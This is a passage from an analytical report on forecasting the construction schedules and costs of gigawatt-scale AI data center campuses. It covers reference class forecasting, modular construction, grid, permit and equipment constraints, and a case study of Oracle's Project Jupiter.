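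Evidence about schedules is scarcer, partly because the UK Department for Transport applies the method only to costs. In *Reference Class Forecasting to improve time and cost forecasts*, Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam tested it on 52 real projects from several industries, after asking 76 managers what makes projects similar. It improved forecasts by an average of 4.3 percentage points for time and 2.6 for cost. Matching projects on five characteristics improved time forecasts by 6.9 points, while matching on one improved them by 2.2, so a class of more similar projects worked better than a larger class. When the researchers increased the uplift to allow for variation within each class, they overcorrected, and the forecasts became worse than the managers' original ones.

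*Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (Batselier and Vanhoucke, 2016) also found that the method forecast both time and cost better than Monte Carlo simulation and earned value management, which extrapolates from progress and spending so far. Park objects that earlier tests of this kind apply the method in hindsight to finished projects. They can't show how planners behave when a forecast affects their funding.

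The clearest failure of reference class forecasting is Denmark's programme to replace its railway signals. Themsen (2019), in *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation*, describes how the rail agency used the method to set a budget of 23.6 billion kroner, which parliament approved in January 2009. The agency's chief executive and finance chief resigned soon after it admitted to difficulties in November 2015. Over the next two years, the new managers announced that they would spend the whole reserve of 4.3 billion kroner, finish at least nine years late and reduce the project's ambitions. Themsen concludes that the method can't remove bias, because people with their own interests still produce the estimate.

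When Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui cited the Edinburgh tram as a failure, Flyvbjerg and colleagues replied that a budget with an 80% chance of being enough should prove too small one time in five, and that Edinburgh's planners later abandoned the method. The point about probability is correct, but it would excuse any single failure, so only a large group of forecasts can show whether the probabilities are right. Park's 39 projects provide some support for budgets with a 50% chance of being enough. The Danish case shows a different weakness, since a cost uplift did nothing to protect the schedule or the scope.

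### If the technology is new

Builders of AI campuses can object that nobody has finished enough gigawatt sites to form a reference class. Supporters of forecasting from past projects partly agree, and *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* rules the method out for nuclear plants with radically different designs.

But Flyvbjerg argues that most projects are new to the people building them but use technology that others already know. This is true of much of a campus, which consists of concrete, chillers, turbines and transformers in unusual quantities. The chips change quickly, but teams have installed earlier generations many times. The builder's own schedule has the same problem, because it also relies on somebody's experience of how long such work takes.

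When past projects are a poor match for the new one, a sensible forecaster widens the range. For the invented campus, a forecaster who doubts that ordinary data centers are a good guide could keep the median of 23.6 months and raise σ from 0.211 to 0.3. This moves the 80% date from early May to the middle of July 2029. The adjustment is a guess, but the forecast is still based on real outcomes.

### If people spend the uplift

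Published uplifts may also cause some of the overspending they are meant to predict. Flyvbjerg repeats a construction-industry saying that reserves get spent because they are there, and accepts that some projects will have larger reserves than they need. He recommends tight contracts and strict cost control alongside the uplift.

The test results suggest that projects don't always spend their whole reserve. The median British project in Park's sample cost about 5% less than its budget, and three-quarters of the Australian road projects studied by Liu and colleagues stayed within budget. Some of them might have cost even less with smaller reserves. An owner can reduce the temptation to spend the reserve by holding it centrally and giving the contractor the original budget. The owner can treat time the same way, so that the contractor on the invented campus keeps working toward July 2028 while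 the tenant plans for May 2029.

Park mentions a subtler risk, that planners will become more optimistic because they know somebody will correct their figures. A developer who expects tenants to add 34% to every schedule could promise 13.4 months for an 18-month job, and the tenants' correction would only bring the forecast back to 18 months. If enough developers did this, past slippage would understate future slippage, and forecasters would have to recalculate the uplift from newer projects.

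## Adjusting for modular construction and repetition

The forecast for the invented campus assumed that it would slip about as much as other data centers do. Its builders could reasonably object that they should do better with modular construction, in which workers make and test repeated units in a factory and then join them on site. Solar farms, which have the smallest overruns on record, are built in much the same way. A gigawatt campus repeats the same rack nearly ten thousand times, the same hall many times and often the same building.

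### Why repeated units should help

*Four Ways to Scale Up* (Flyvbjerg, 2021) starts with a 1990s program in Nepal, which Flyvbjerg helped plan, to build 20,000 schools and classrooms. The planners chose three basic designs and assigned one to each village based on the slope of the mountainside. Builders covered 19 districts in about a year, applied what they had learned to later districts, and finished the program years early. Flyvbjerg concludes that repetition lets builders learn from each unit and test a design on a few units before committing to thousands.

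Owners can also use the finished units while crews build the rest, whereas a dam generates no power early in its construction. Tesla divided its battery factory in Nevada into 21 blocks that could each operate alone. Construction began in late 2014, and production started within about a year. Only three blocks (14%) were complete at the grand opening in July 2016.

Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives*, tested the argument on the same 11,011 projects that researchers had used to study the fat tail of IT costs. They use "modular native" for anything whose basic building block is modular from the start, such as a solar farm, which is built from cells that form panels and panels that form arrays. They classify solar power, wind power, transmission lines and pipelines as modular natives. The 612 projects in this group went over budget by 12% on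 average, compared with 54% for the other 19 project types. Only 8.3% went over by more than half, compared with 18.7% of the others. The tail exponent α was 2.63 for the modular natives and 0.97 for the rest, which means extreme overruns were much rarer in the first group. The paper also calls data centers modular natives, but it has no data on them.

These figures probably overstate the gap. There is no good way to measure how modular a project type is, so the researchers ranked all 23 types by average overrun and argued that the four with the lowest were naturally modular. A group drawn from the best performers is bound to beat the rest. Pipelines account for 437 of the modular group's 612 projects, and their average overrun of 14% is almost the same as the 15% for roads, which were put in the other group. IT projects make up just over half of that other group, and without them its average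 overrun falls from 54% to 33%. Solar's average of 1% is still impressive, though it comes from 41 projects. The comparison also covers only costs, while most people forecasting an AI campus care more about the completion date.

### How learning curves work

In the 1930s the American engineer Theodore Wright noticed that each time aircraft production doubled, the labor needed for one more plane fell by 20%. That percentage is the learning rate, and the pattern is now called Wright's law:

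Labor for unit n = labor for unit 1 × n^(−b), where b = −log₂(1 − learning rate)

Flyvbjerg and colleagues say that learning rates are typically between 5% and 30%, and give 20% for the cost of solar panels.

Suppose a campus has eight identical buildings, the first takes 500,000 hours of electrical and mechanical work, and the learning rate is 10%. Then b is 0.152. The second building takes 450,000 hours, the fourth 405,000 and the eighth about 365,000. The average across all eight buildings is 18% below the hours for the first.

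Learning makes the work cheaper and faster, but it doesn't necessarily bring the actual cost and schedule closer to the plan. A builder who expected a learning rate of 20% would have allowed 256,000 hours for the eighth building and overrun that allowance by 42%.

Crews also need time to learn. A developer in a hurry may start all eight buildings within a few months of each other, before anyone has finished the first and found out what went wrong. Experienced companies also gain less from repetition. If a company has already built 100 similar halls, a 10% learning rate would cut the hours per hall by only about 1% over its next eight. Its past projects already reflect most of what it has learned.

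Evidence of falling costs at gigawatt scale is hard to find. *Data Centre Trends Report 2026*, from Soben, a construction consultancy owned by Accenture, puts the cost of gigawatt AI sites at up to $17 million per megawatt, compared with $8–10 million for ordinary cloud data centers. Soben interprets this as a sign that economies of scale are not producing the expected savings. But AI sites need denser equipment and more advanced cooling, so the comparison is weak evidence on whether the tenth AI building costs less than the first.

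### What a factory can and cannot make

In *The Wild Wild West Of LEGO Datacenters*, Bontigui, Wen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) estimated for SemiAnalysis how much of data center construction can move into factories, using a 50 MW liquid-cooled hall as their example.

| Stage | Usual time | What factories can take over |
|---|---|---|
| Groundworks | 4–6 months | Almost nothing, because crews must level the land and pour foundations on site |
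| Structure and shell | 2.5–4.5 months | Steel frames, wall panels and cladding |
| Electrical and mechanical work | 7–11 months | Wired power rooms, cooling equipment mounted on frames called skids, and prewired halls |
| Commissioning | 3–8 months | Tests of individual units, but not of the whole system |

At Abilene, each building used about 672 factory-made wall panels. The manufacturer produced them in under 40 days, and crews put up 15 to 20 a day, which helped them enclose a building in less than eight weeks. The biggest savings come from electrical and mechanical work, which factory workers can do while other crews prepare the ground. Bontigui and colleagues estimate that a fully modular hall needs 63% fewer hours of this work on site, and 85% fewer hours from licensed electricians, who are scarce.

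Amazon has gone furthest with prewired halls. Its Project Houdini divides a standard data hall into skids about 45 feet long, which cuts installation from as much as 15 weeks to two or three. Amazon aims to have the first server room ready about 25 weeks after construction starts. In December 2026 its cloud business, AWS, said it could bring new capacity online in about a year instead of 30 months, according to EconoTimes' *AWS Reworks Expansion to Add Data Center Capacity in About One Year*. Factories now do about half of the electrical and mechanical assembly. But AWS counts its releases in single rooms, so the one-year figure may apply to a room rather than a campus.

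Meta concentrated on building the shell faster. At its Prometheus campus in New Albany, Ohio, it has put up halls of fabric stretched over aluminum frames, each about 125,000 square feet. Eight were standing by April 2026, nine months after Meta announced them, while the site's first five permanent buildings had taken two to three years. Morales (2026) reports in *Meta putting up tents across the US to house AI servers* that one structure takes three months to build. But Tech Times' *Meta Builds AI Data Centers in Tents* (2026) reports that the method brings computing capacity online in roughly half the usual time. That gain is much smaller, as one would expect, because a tent doesn't speed up the power supply, cooling or testing. A tent will also wear out sooner than a steel or concrete building.

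Commissioning is the hardest stage to shorten. A factory can run a power room at full load, but the utility supply, generators and batteries are connected only on site. Engineers must then run them together and simulate failures, such as the loss of one of the two power feeds. They can save time by testing early modules while later ones arrive, but the final test requires all of them. Bontigui and colleagues warn that some schedules of six to nine months depend partly on cutting these tests short, which shifts risk to the operating period.

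Adding up the stages, they estimate that full modular construction takes 12 to 18 months instead of 18 to 24, a saving of about 36%, or seven to nine months. The saving is about 30% compared with current practice, since most builders already use some preassembled equipment. Martucci (2026), in *Modular approach can speed data center construction by 30%*, reports a similar figure from the manufacturer Flex. Some vendors claim savings of up to 85%, but only for narrow parts of the job, such as installing overhead power lines in a hall.

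The cost saving is about 8%, from $14.6 million to $13.5 million per megawatt. For a gigawatt, that comes to $1.1 billion, less than 3% of a $40 billion budget that includes chips. Bontigui and colleagues value opening a 50 MW hall eight months earlier at about $200 million to an owner that also owns the chips, well above the $55 million construction saving on the same hall. Builders may pay extra for speed. Soben describes a US hyperscaler that accepted a 25% higher bid from a contractor to meet a demanding schedule.

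These estimates come from a model, not from the records of finished campuses. Companies that sell modular equipment or build with it, including Schneider Electric and Aligned, contributed to the research. The estimates are still more useful than the vendors' own claims because they measure time from groundbreaking and include the stages that factory production can't shorten.

### A faster plan can slip just as much

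Builders who adopt a faster method usually promise an earlier date, which they can also miss. *How to Solve Big Problems* (Ansar and Flyvbjerg, 2022) compares NASA's space missions, many of them one-off designs, with those of SpaceX, which reuses and improves the same family of rockets. SpaceX missions took an average of 49 months and NASA's took 82. Cost overruns were 1% for SpaceX and 90% for NASA. The cost comparison somewhat overstates SpaceX's advantage, because the researchers had to measure its costs from the signing of the contract and NASA's from the earlier decision to build.

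However, all 15 SpaceX missions with schedule data were late, by an average of 40%, compared with 57% for NASA. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.48), though a real difference could easily go undetected in a sample of 15. Ansar and Flyvbjerg attribute SpaceX's delays mainly to Elon Musk's habit of announcing optimistic dates to motivate his staff and attract customers and investors. AI developers have the same reasons to announce optimistic dates.

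If two projects slip by the same percentage, the one with the shorter schedule is delayed by fewer months. For example, if both slip by 34%, a modular building with a 14-month schedule opens after about 19 months, about five months late, while a conventional building with a 22-month schedule opens after about 29 months, more than seven months late. But some delays, such as a wait for a grid connection, don't get shorter when the schedule does, so modular projects could slip by a higher percentage.

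Bontigui and colleagues point out that faster construction helps only if the building is on the critical path. If modular methods finish the building in month 14 instead of month 22, but power arrives in month 20, the owner gains two months instead of eight.

Some builders try to save time by starting before they have finished the design. Flyvbjerg considers this very risky and notes that his team in Nepal completed its designs first. The *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* recommends modules for large projects but warns that cutting the planning phase to save time leads to failure. Forecasters should therefore be more cautious when an announcement promises both a new modular design and an immediate start.

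### Fixed designs and changing chips

A factory-built power room needs a final design before work starts, whereas a crew wiring one on site can change some details partway through. Changes requested by the customer can add about eight weeks to factory work. Factory construction therefore suits solar farms better than AI campuses, where the equipment keeps changing.

Sankar, Bradford and O'Farrell write in *Data Center Industrialization Primer* (2026), a report for the investment firm Dynamo, that a new generation of AI chips arrives every two to three years. A site designed for Nvidia's H100 may need unbudgeted power and cooling upgrades to install the newer B200. Dynamo invests in companies that hope to solve such problems, but other evidence also shows that requirements can change quickly. Soben cites estimates that the share of AI data centers with liquid cooling rose from 14% in 2024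 to 33% in 2025, and would reach 40% in 2026. Power systems are changing too. Engineers have well-tested templates for the usual alternating current, but Bontigui and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that the few reference designs for the new 800-volt direct current systems were immature.

The risk that a new chip generation will overtake the design depends on how long before opening the builder has to finalize it. If a new generation arrives every 30 months, a design finalized 20 months before opening has a two-in-three chance of being overtaken, and one finalized 15 months before has a one-in-two chance. Modular construction lowers this risk if it shortens the time between finalizing the design and opening, and raises it if the factory needs the final design much earlier than a site crew would. An owner can always install the older chips, but a tenant may not want them, and a redesign for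 newer chips was among the reasons for delay at Denton.

Builders can also design for change. Aligned keeps the same chilled-water loop in all its buildings and lets each hall use air cooling, liquid cooling or both. A Flex executive told Martucci that moving power and cooling equipment outside the halls could help "future-proof" them, and Soben suggests that owners could swap old modules for new ones. Flyvbjerg similarly advises in Construction Briefing that megaprojects should leave room for technologies that last only two or three years. The advice is sensible, but most of the evidence that it works for AI halls comes from companies describing their own products.

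### Queues and shared faults

Developers who buy factory-built modules have to wait their turn at the factory. Bontigui and colleagues report that modules from Vertiv, one of the largest suppliers, take more than 12 months to arrive. If a developer orders power rooms on the day it breaks ground, crews will finish the groundworks and shell in about eight and a half months, then wait at least another three and a half months for the power rooms. That wait uses up almost half of the time that modular construction is meant to save. Large customers can avoid it. The developer QTS, for example, has about 7 million square feet of warehouse space in Kansas, where it keeps equipment before it knows which building will need it. New developers have no such stock, and the big manufacturers favor large orders.

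Transport adds smaller risks. Loads wider than about 16 feet can require a review of the bridges on the route, which takes one to three weeks in each state. The limits differ by state, so a module designed to pass through Virginia without a review may need one in Ohio. Developers also told Bontigui and colleagues about a truck that tipped over in West Virginia while carrying a large backup-power module.

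When modules are built in a factory, more than 95% of inspection points should pass the first time, compared with 60–70% on a building site. But operators and contractors have recently complained that modules are unreliable and perform worse than claimed. Sending a team to repair them on site can use up all the time saved by building them in a factory.

A fault in a repeated design can affect every copy. For example, eight buildings might each have a 10% chance of a fault that takes three months to fix. If the buildings have different designs and the faults are independent, there is a 43% chance (0.9^8) that none has a fault and a one in 100 million chance that all eight do. If they share a design and the fault lies in that design, there is a 90% chance that none has it and a 10% chance that all eight do. The campus with the shared design is more likely to be finished on time, but a design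 fault may leave the owner with no working building.

As a precaution, Flyvbjerg recommends finishing and testing one building before starting the others. A developer that starts all eight at once loses that protection unless it has already operated a building of the same design elsewhere.

### How far to move a forecast

Builders tend to present modular construction as a single advantage, but speed, predictability and early use affect a forecast in different ways.

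The evidence for modular construction is strongest on speed. SemiAnalysis's model, Amazon's reported times and Meta's halls all show substantial savings, though of different sizes. But an 18-month plan for a gigawatt campus almost certainly assumes modular construction already, so taking off more time would count the benefit twice. An adjustment makes sense when the forecast is based on how long earlier data centers took. The formula that Brandsaas and colleagues derived from those projects gives 24 months for a $10 billion project. A forecaster could take off about 15% if the builder is using factory-made power and cooling skids, for a total of 20 to 21 months, and at most 30% if nearly everything possible comes from a factory, for a total of 17. Both reductions are relative to current practice in SemiAnalysis's model. The builder should be able to show that it has reserved space in the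 factory's schedule.

The evidence that modular, repeated construction makes projects more predictable is good for costs but weak for dates. In the space data, SpaceX's average slippage was 30% lower than NASA's, but the difference could be due to chance. Giving it half weight would reduce the 34% slippage assumed for the invented campus to about 29% and move the expected opening from early January 2029 to early December 2028. This adjustment suits a company that has already finished several copies of the same design, but it is generous for a developer building its first campus. The data centers behind the 34% figure probably included some modular ones, which is another reason to keep the adjustment small. The 90% date should stay in late July 2029, because a shared fault or a change of chips could delay a modular campus as badly as any other.

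For costs, the earlier budget assumed an average overrun of 25% on $11 billion of buildings, cooling and site works. Moving that rate halfway toward the 12% for modular natives lowers the expected cost by about $0.7 billion, less than 2% of the $45.7 billion total. The same discount shouldn't be applied to the chips.

Using each building as soon as it is finished doesn't change the campus's completion date, but it can greatly reduce the losses from a delay. Suppose the invented campus has eight buildings of 125 MW each, due to open one a month from month 11 to month 18, and all of them slip by six months. When the last one opens in month 24, the other seven have already supplied 3,500 megawatt-months of computing. At $1 million per megawatt-month, the low end of SemiAnalysis's rule of thumb for cloud companies, they have brought in $3.5 billion in revenue, while a campus that opened all at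 once in month 24 would have earned nothing by then.

A forecast for a phased campus should give the capacity expected at several dates, such as the end of each quarter, as well as the date of completion. Owners benefit most from phasing if they rent out computing in small amounts, because they can sell each hall's output as soon as the hall passes its tests. An AI company that wants all of a gigawatt campus for a single training run still has to wait for the last building.

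## Adjusting for power, permits and equipment

Prefabrication can shorten the work on a data hall, but it doesn't speed up grid connections, permits or land rights for a gas pipeline. These are the least modular parts of a campus. Each site has its own grid, neighbors and permit rules, so builders learn less from one campus that they can use on the next. These parts also become more likely to be on the critical path as builders get faster at everything else.

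Suppose a campus needs a building, a power supply and a set of operating permits, and each is equally and independently likely to be ready in month 16, 18 or 20. Each takes 18 months on average, but the campus can't open until all three are ready, which on average is month 19.3. If modular construction makes the building ready four months earlier, the average opening moves only to month 18.9, a gain of about two weeks.

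### When every condition must be met

If power, permits and equipment each have an 80% chance of being on time, and the three are independent, the chance that all of them are on time is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. A builder who is fairly confident about each part may therefore have only about an even chance of meeting the promised date. To raise that chance to 80%, each part would need about a 93% chance of being on time.

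Delays often share a cause. A hostile county can hold up both a building permit and a power line, and a shortage of transformers can affect both the substation and the halls. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a problem that delays all three parts, and that without this problem each part has an 89% chance of being on time. Each part still has an 80% chance overall (0.9 × 0.89), but the chance that all three are on time rises to 63%. If a single cause determined whether all three were on time, that chance would be 80%.

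Shared causes also make it more likely that all three parts are late at once. The chance is less than 1% if the parts are independent, and about 10% with the shared problem.

The combined figure can also fall below 51%, to as little as 40%, if solving one problem tends to create another. For example, a builder may avoid a long wait for a grid connection by adding a gas plant, which then needs an air permit.

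### Grid connections, equipment and workers

In June 2026, Knuhtsen and colleagues put the wait for a grid connection at 7 to 10 years in several metropolitan areas. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that the wait in Northern Virginia grew from two years to as much as seven, and that Ohio's largest utility stopped taking requests.

Many of the projects in these queues will never be built. In April 2026 the Texas grid operator was assessing requests for more than 410 GW, nearly five times the state's record demand, and Knuhtsen and colleagues classed 311 GW of those requests as phantom data centers. Texas now asks applicants to prove that they control a site, pay at least $100,000 for a study and accept supply cuts when the grid is short of power. Speculative requests have slowed since then. A serious project may therefore wait less than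 the queue's length suggests, and the date in its own connection agreement is better evidence of when it will get power than any regional average.

The site also needs transformers, which change the voltage, and switchgear, the breakers and switches that control the current and isolate faults. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that most critical equipment takes more than a year to arrive. Several large manufacturers, including GE Vernova and Hitachi Energy, have sold their main product lines three to four years ahead. One small component can delay a transformer. Suppliers quote delivery times of three to five years for one type of bushing, an insulated part that carries current. New factories will take time to help. Hitachi announced one in Virginia in September 2025 and doesn't expect to open it until 2028.

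These waits apply to a customer ordering now. A hyperscaler that paid its deposits two years ago may already have its transformers in a warehouse, so a forecaster needs to know when the developer placed its order. A developer that plans to open in 18 months but has not yet ordered a transformer that takes three years to arrive will open at least 18 months late, plus installation time. Equipment can also fail on site. Knuhtsen and colleagues suspect that an exploding transformer contributed to the delays at Core Scientific's Denton campus.

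Developers that build their own power plants also face a queue for equipment. Cleanview reports waits of up to seven years for combined-cycle gas turbines, the efficient type that utilities use. The three largest manufacturers lost money when a gas boom ended in the early 2000s, and they don't plan to expand production much. Developers have turned to smaller machines, such as turbines derived from jet engines, but waits for those have grown too. The developer Vantage ordered more than 670 gas engines to supply 2.58 GW for a campus in Shackelford County, Texas. Each engine produces less than 4 MW, so a fault in one would barely reduce the campus's power supply.

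A shortage of electricians and pipefitters usually slows a project gradually. In the earlier example of eight identical buildings, the electrical and mechanical work took about 3.3 million hours in total, or a year's work for some 1,640 people. With a fifth fewer workers, the same job takes 15 months. Owners can often fix the shortage by spending more. At Abilene they have paid inflated wages and housed workers on site, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues, who think the experience is pushing the same companies toward factory-built equipment.

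### Air permits and local opposition

A gas power plant needs an air permit, and in the United States the type of permit depends on how much the plant could emit. For many gas plants, the threshold is 250 tons a year of a pollutant such as nitrogen oxides. Plants above it count as major sources and face a much longer review, so developers try to stay just below it. Cleanview reports that the developer of the Vineland campus in New Jersey secured 400 MW of engines from a Norwegian manufacturer but repeatedly failed to get a minor-source permit. A major-source permit would take years, and the state might not grant one.

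Public opposition has become common. By April 2026, legislators in at least 12 states had proposed moratoriums on new data center permits, and at least four Indiana counties had adopted them. The Next Web's *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year* (2026) says 500 American towns have blocked data centers.

Knuhtsen and colleagues think these numbers overstate the effect of opposition on construction. None of the four Indiana counties had a data center. Maine nearly banned data centers statewide before the governor vetoed the ban, but developers had planned less than 5 MW there. Most proposals that opponents defeat have no equipment on order and no grid agreement. A developer that expects to lose a vote will often withdraw and try somewhere with less opposition.

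Their argument is convincing for total construction but less reassuring about a particular campus. A company that moves a project to another county may still get its computing power, even though the forecast for the original site turns out completely wrong. Where a developer has already spent too much to leave, opponents can still delay hearings, permits and rights of way by months.

### Ways around the queue

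The simplest workaround is to order early. Hyperscalers now reserve transformers and switchgear while they are still deciding what to build, and buyers of on-site power systems commonly pay 10% to 15% in advance to hold a place in the queue. Developers with less capital can't do this as easily. Some buyers also buy from Chinese manufacturers, and Knuhtsen and colleagues think xAI probably uses Chinese transformers or breakers.

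Other companies pay the utility to expand. Meta is covering the full cost of building and running a power plant that the utility Entergy will dedicate to Meta's data center. Oracle is supplying batteries to DTE, a Michigan utility, to help meet Oracle's demand there. Batteries can help because a grid may have enough power for a new campus except in the busiest hours. A developer can also buy or lease land that already has a grid connection or will soon have one.

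Some of these workarounds reduce the number of things that can go wrong, and others increase it. Suppose a campus could open with either a grid connection or its own power plant, and each independently has an 80% chance of being ready on time. The chance that at least one is ready is 1 − (0.2 × 0.2) = 96%. If permits and equipment each still have an 80% chance of being ready, the chance of opening on time rises from 51% to 61%.

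Many developers rely entirely on their own power plants instead of the grid. A gas plant needs generating equipment, an air permit and a fuel supply, so the developer has replaced one condition, a grid connection, with three. If each has an independent 80% chance of being ready on time, the power supply has a 51% chance.

### On-site generation as a bet

OpenAI and its partners are doing this on the largest scale. Cleanview counts 6.8 GW of generation that they are building for their Stargate campuses, at considerable extra cost.

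Sovacool's team also found significant cost and time overruns at gas-fired power plants. In Flyvbjerg and Gardner's book, fossil plants go over budget by 16% on average and pipelines by 14%, much less than nuclear plants. Those figures cover only cost, and researchers measure them from the final decision to invest. A year spent waiting for a permit or a pipeline route before that decision doesn't count as an overrun, even if finished data halls are standing empty.

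The first results of on-site generation are mixed. At Abilene, Crusoe had two buildings in operation 12 months after their walls started going up, faster than any other project Cleanview has measured. But during the first winter, the site went offline for days at a time because of problems with power and cooling equipment. Cleanview also notes that the first campus to reach a gigawatt, which Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana, runs on grid power. This is limited evidence against on-site generation, because a company that can get a gigawatt from the grid quickly has little reason to build a power plant. The sites with on-site generation therefore tend to be those where the grid was slow.

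Whether a developer should build its own power plant depends on how soon the grid could supply the site. Suppose the plant has a 60% chance of starting in month 18 and otherwise starts in month 42. The average is 0.6 × 18 + 0.4 × 42 = 27.6 months. If the utility offers a connection in seven years, the developer should build the plant, because even the later start is three and a half years sooner. If the utility offers one in two years, waiting for the grid is faster on average.

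On-site generation can therefore make a campus open sooner but miss its announced date by more. In the seven-year case, the developer is right to build the plant, even though the campus has a 40% chance of opening two years late. A tenant choosing between sites should compare expected opening dates, while an investor who has been given a date should consider the risk of that delay.

### Project Jupiter

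Project Jupiter is a 2.5 GW campus under construction in Doña Ana County, New Mexico. Oracle will lease it to run computing for OpenAI. The Next Web reports that the developers, Stack and BorderPlex Digital Assets, have talked of investing up to $165 billion. The campus depends on power generated on site. The original schedule had construction starting at the end of 2025 and operation beginning a year later.

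In November 2025 a company called Acoma applied to the New Mexico Environment Department for permits for two gas plants, East and West. It asked for limits of 248.90 and 249.97 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, which kept each plant just below the 250-ton threshold. If the two were counted as one plant, the combined limit would be almost twice the threshold. The department calculated that East could emit up to 521 tons and West up to 388, and objected that it couldn't enforce limits so close to the threshold. The developers had not settled on the equipment, and the West application listed 34 turbines of two makes, "depending on availability for purchase".

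The department accepted the applications as complete in January 2026, which meant only that it could start its review. It then received more than 7,000 public comments. In late March it ordered a public hearing and moved its decision from 22 April to 21 July, as News From The States reported.

On 27 April the developers withdrew the turbine applications. Oracle (2026) announced that the campus would instead use up to 2.45 GW of fuel cells from Bloom Energy, which make electricity from gas through a chemical reaction. The new design would emit about 37 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, and it avoided the wait for turbines. But the developers had to apply for a new air permit, and Bloom's fuel cells had mostly powered sites of a few megawatts. Like the turbines, the fuel cells needed a gas pipeline.

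That pipeline, which would be 17 miles long and carry up to 400 million cubic feet of gas a day, had already run into permitting problems. The pipeline company Transwestern signed a contract in September 2025 that set 15 August 2026 as the date for the first gas, and in January it applied to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) for fast-track approval. On 20 March the New Mexico State Land Office refused to let the pipeline cross state land. In April FERC staff objected because the application lacked clearance from the state's historic preservation office, and Transwestern failed to resolve the objection within the 30 days allowed.

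On 15 May FERC opened a full review under Section 7 of the Natural Gas Act, the federal law on interstate pipelines, and demanded an analysis of routes that avoided state land. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, Transwestern replied in sworn filings that there was no viable alternative.

Oracle nevertheless told investors on 10 June that it would deliver the campus to its customer in the first half of 2027. Eight days later, Knuhtsen and colleagues wrote that federal records did not support that date, and they forecast first power in 2029.

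On 15 July the state land commissioner, Stephanie Garcia Richard, refused the pipeline route a second time, citing its burden on the state's water and its greenhouse gas emissions. Oracle said the project was still on schedule (Oladimeji, 2026, *New Mexico Rejects Gas Pipeline for Oracle's 2.5GW Project Jupiter Data Center*). In August Transwestern moved the pipeline's opening to 1 February 2027. Oracle's schedule was barely possible with that date, and Transwestern still had no permission to cross the state land.

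The air permit was also behind schedule. The Environment Department had until 23 November to decide, and in July Oracle complained to News From The States that an October hearing would leave too little time. On 23 August the state Supreme Court paused the process. An environmental group, New Energy Economy, had argued that the hearing officer rushed the timetable and denied its requests for evidence, according to Searchlight New Mexico. The court rejected two challenges in mid-September and let the process resume, as reported in KSFR's *New Mexico Supreme Court rejects 2 Project Jupiter challenges* (2026).

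In October the developers revised the design again and said the change would cut permitted emissions by about 35% (Oracle, *Project Jupiter Microgrid Cuts Permitted Emissions by 35%*). The hearing was by then scheduled for 7 December, two weeks after the deadline for the decision. In early November the power plant's developer waived the deadline and joined the state in asking to postpone the hearing (Organ Mountain News, *Project Jupiter developer waives air permit deadline*, 2026). Crews were working on the campus in mid-October but had not started on its power plant (Gentin, *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues*, 2026).

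Oracle may be able to supply Project Jupiter with natural gas by truck instead of by pipeline. Gentin (2026), in *Oracle to consider delivering natural gas by truck to Project Jupiter*, reports that the company has supplied a data center in Salt Lake City this way for over a year. A tanker of liquefied gas holds roughly 0.8 million cubic feet, so replacing the whole pipeline would take about 500 deliveries a day, or one every three minutes, which seems impractical. A first phase of 100 MW would need only about 20 a day. The fuel cells would still need their air permit.

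Oracle's date looks out of reach for all but a small part of the campus. In early November 2026, less than eight months remained before the end of June 2027, and the developers had neither a permit nor a power plant. The 2029 forecast is more believable for the full campus, but it may be too late for the first phase because it is based on gas arriving only by pipeline. If the state grants the permit in early 2027, factory-made fuel cells running on gas delivered by truck could provide some power well before 2029.

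If first power comes in 2029, a one-year plan will have taken more than three years. The lognormal forecast for the invented campus put the chance of a delay that extreme at about 1 in 23,000, and the fat-tailed version put it at 1 in 110. Journalists and analysts follow Jupiter partly because it has gone wrong, so we can't use it to estimate how common such delays are, but it is a good reason to prefer the fat-tailed forecast.

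### Adding a missing condition to a forecast

The 34% slippage assumed for the invented campus already includes ordinary waits for power and equipment, because earlier data centers had them too. Applying the 51% calculation as well would count the same delays twice. An extra adjustment makes sense if the site has a problem that few earlier data centers faced, such as a pipeline without an approved route.

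Suppose the invented campus depends on such a pipeline, and the forecaster estimates a 30% chance of a long review that would keep the campus closed until at least 2030. The median opening moves from late December 2028 to the middle of March 2029. The 80% date moves from early May 2029 to 2030 or later, because the chance of opening before 2030 is at most 70%. The forecaster should tell the tenant about both possibilities, because the median alone doesn't show the risk of a much longer wait.

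The 30% estimate is a judgment, and the forecaster should revise it when a regulator or court makes a decision. At Jupiter, FERC's decision in May to open a full review was a reason to raise the estimate sharply, months before Transwestern announced a new date.

### What a developer should have secured

Knuhtsen and colleagues treat a project as moving beyond the speculative stage when it has at least two, and preferably all three, of secured land, a defined power source and approved permits. They also look for deposits on equipment with long delivery times. These criteria are useful for filtering out empty announcements but too lenient for judging a completion date. In June 2026 Project Jupiter arguably passed with two of the three, because it had land and an order for fuel cells, but it had no air permit and no way to get gas.

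A forecaster should look for each item below that applies to the site before giving much weight to an announced date. If any of these items is missing, the forecaster would do best to treat the date as the earliest possible one.

| What the developer needs | Good evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Land | A completed purchase or long lease, and signed rights of way for pipelines and power lines outside the site | An option to buy, or a proposed route |
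| Grid connection | A signed agreement with a date and a number of megawatts for each phase | A place in the queue, or a utility's preliminary estimate |
| On-site power plant | Deposits on specific machines, with delivery dates | A list of models the developer might buy |
| Fuel | A supply route with final approval from regulators and landowners | A gas contract that depends on an unapproved pipeline |
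| Permits | Final construction and air permits, with no serious court challenge pending | An application that the regulator has accepted as complete |
| Transformers, switchgear and cooling | Delivery dates that leave time for installation and testing | The name of a supplier |
| Workers | Contractors who have committed electricians and pipefitters for the months when the site needs them | The number of jobs in a press release |
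| Customer and money | A signed lease and committed financing | A letter of intent |

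## What the first gigawatt campuses show about schedules

By the end of November 2026, three AI campuses had probably passed a gigawatt of facility power: Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, and Abilene. Several others were far enough along to compare their progress with the dates their builders gave. Until then, forecasters had relied on older and mostly much smaller projects, so even a few cases are useful.

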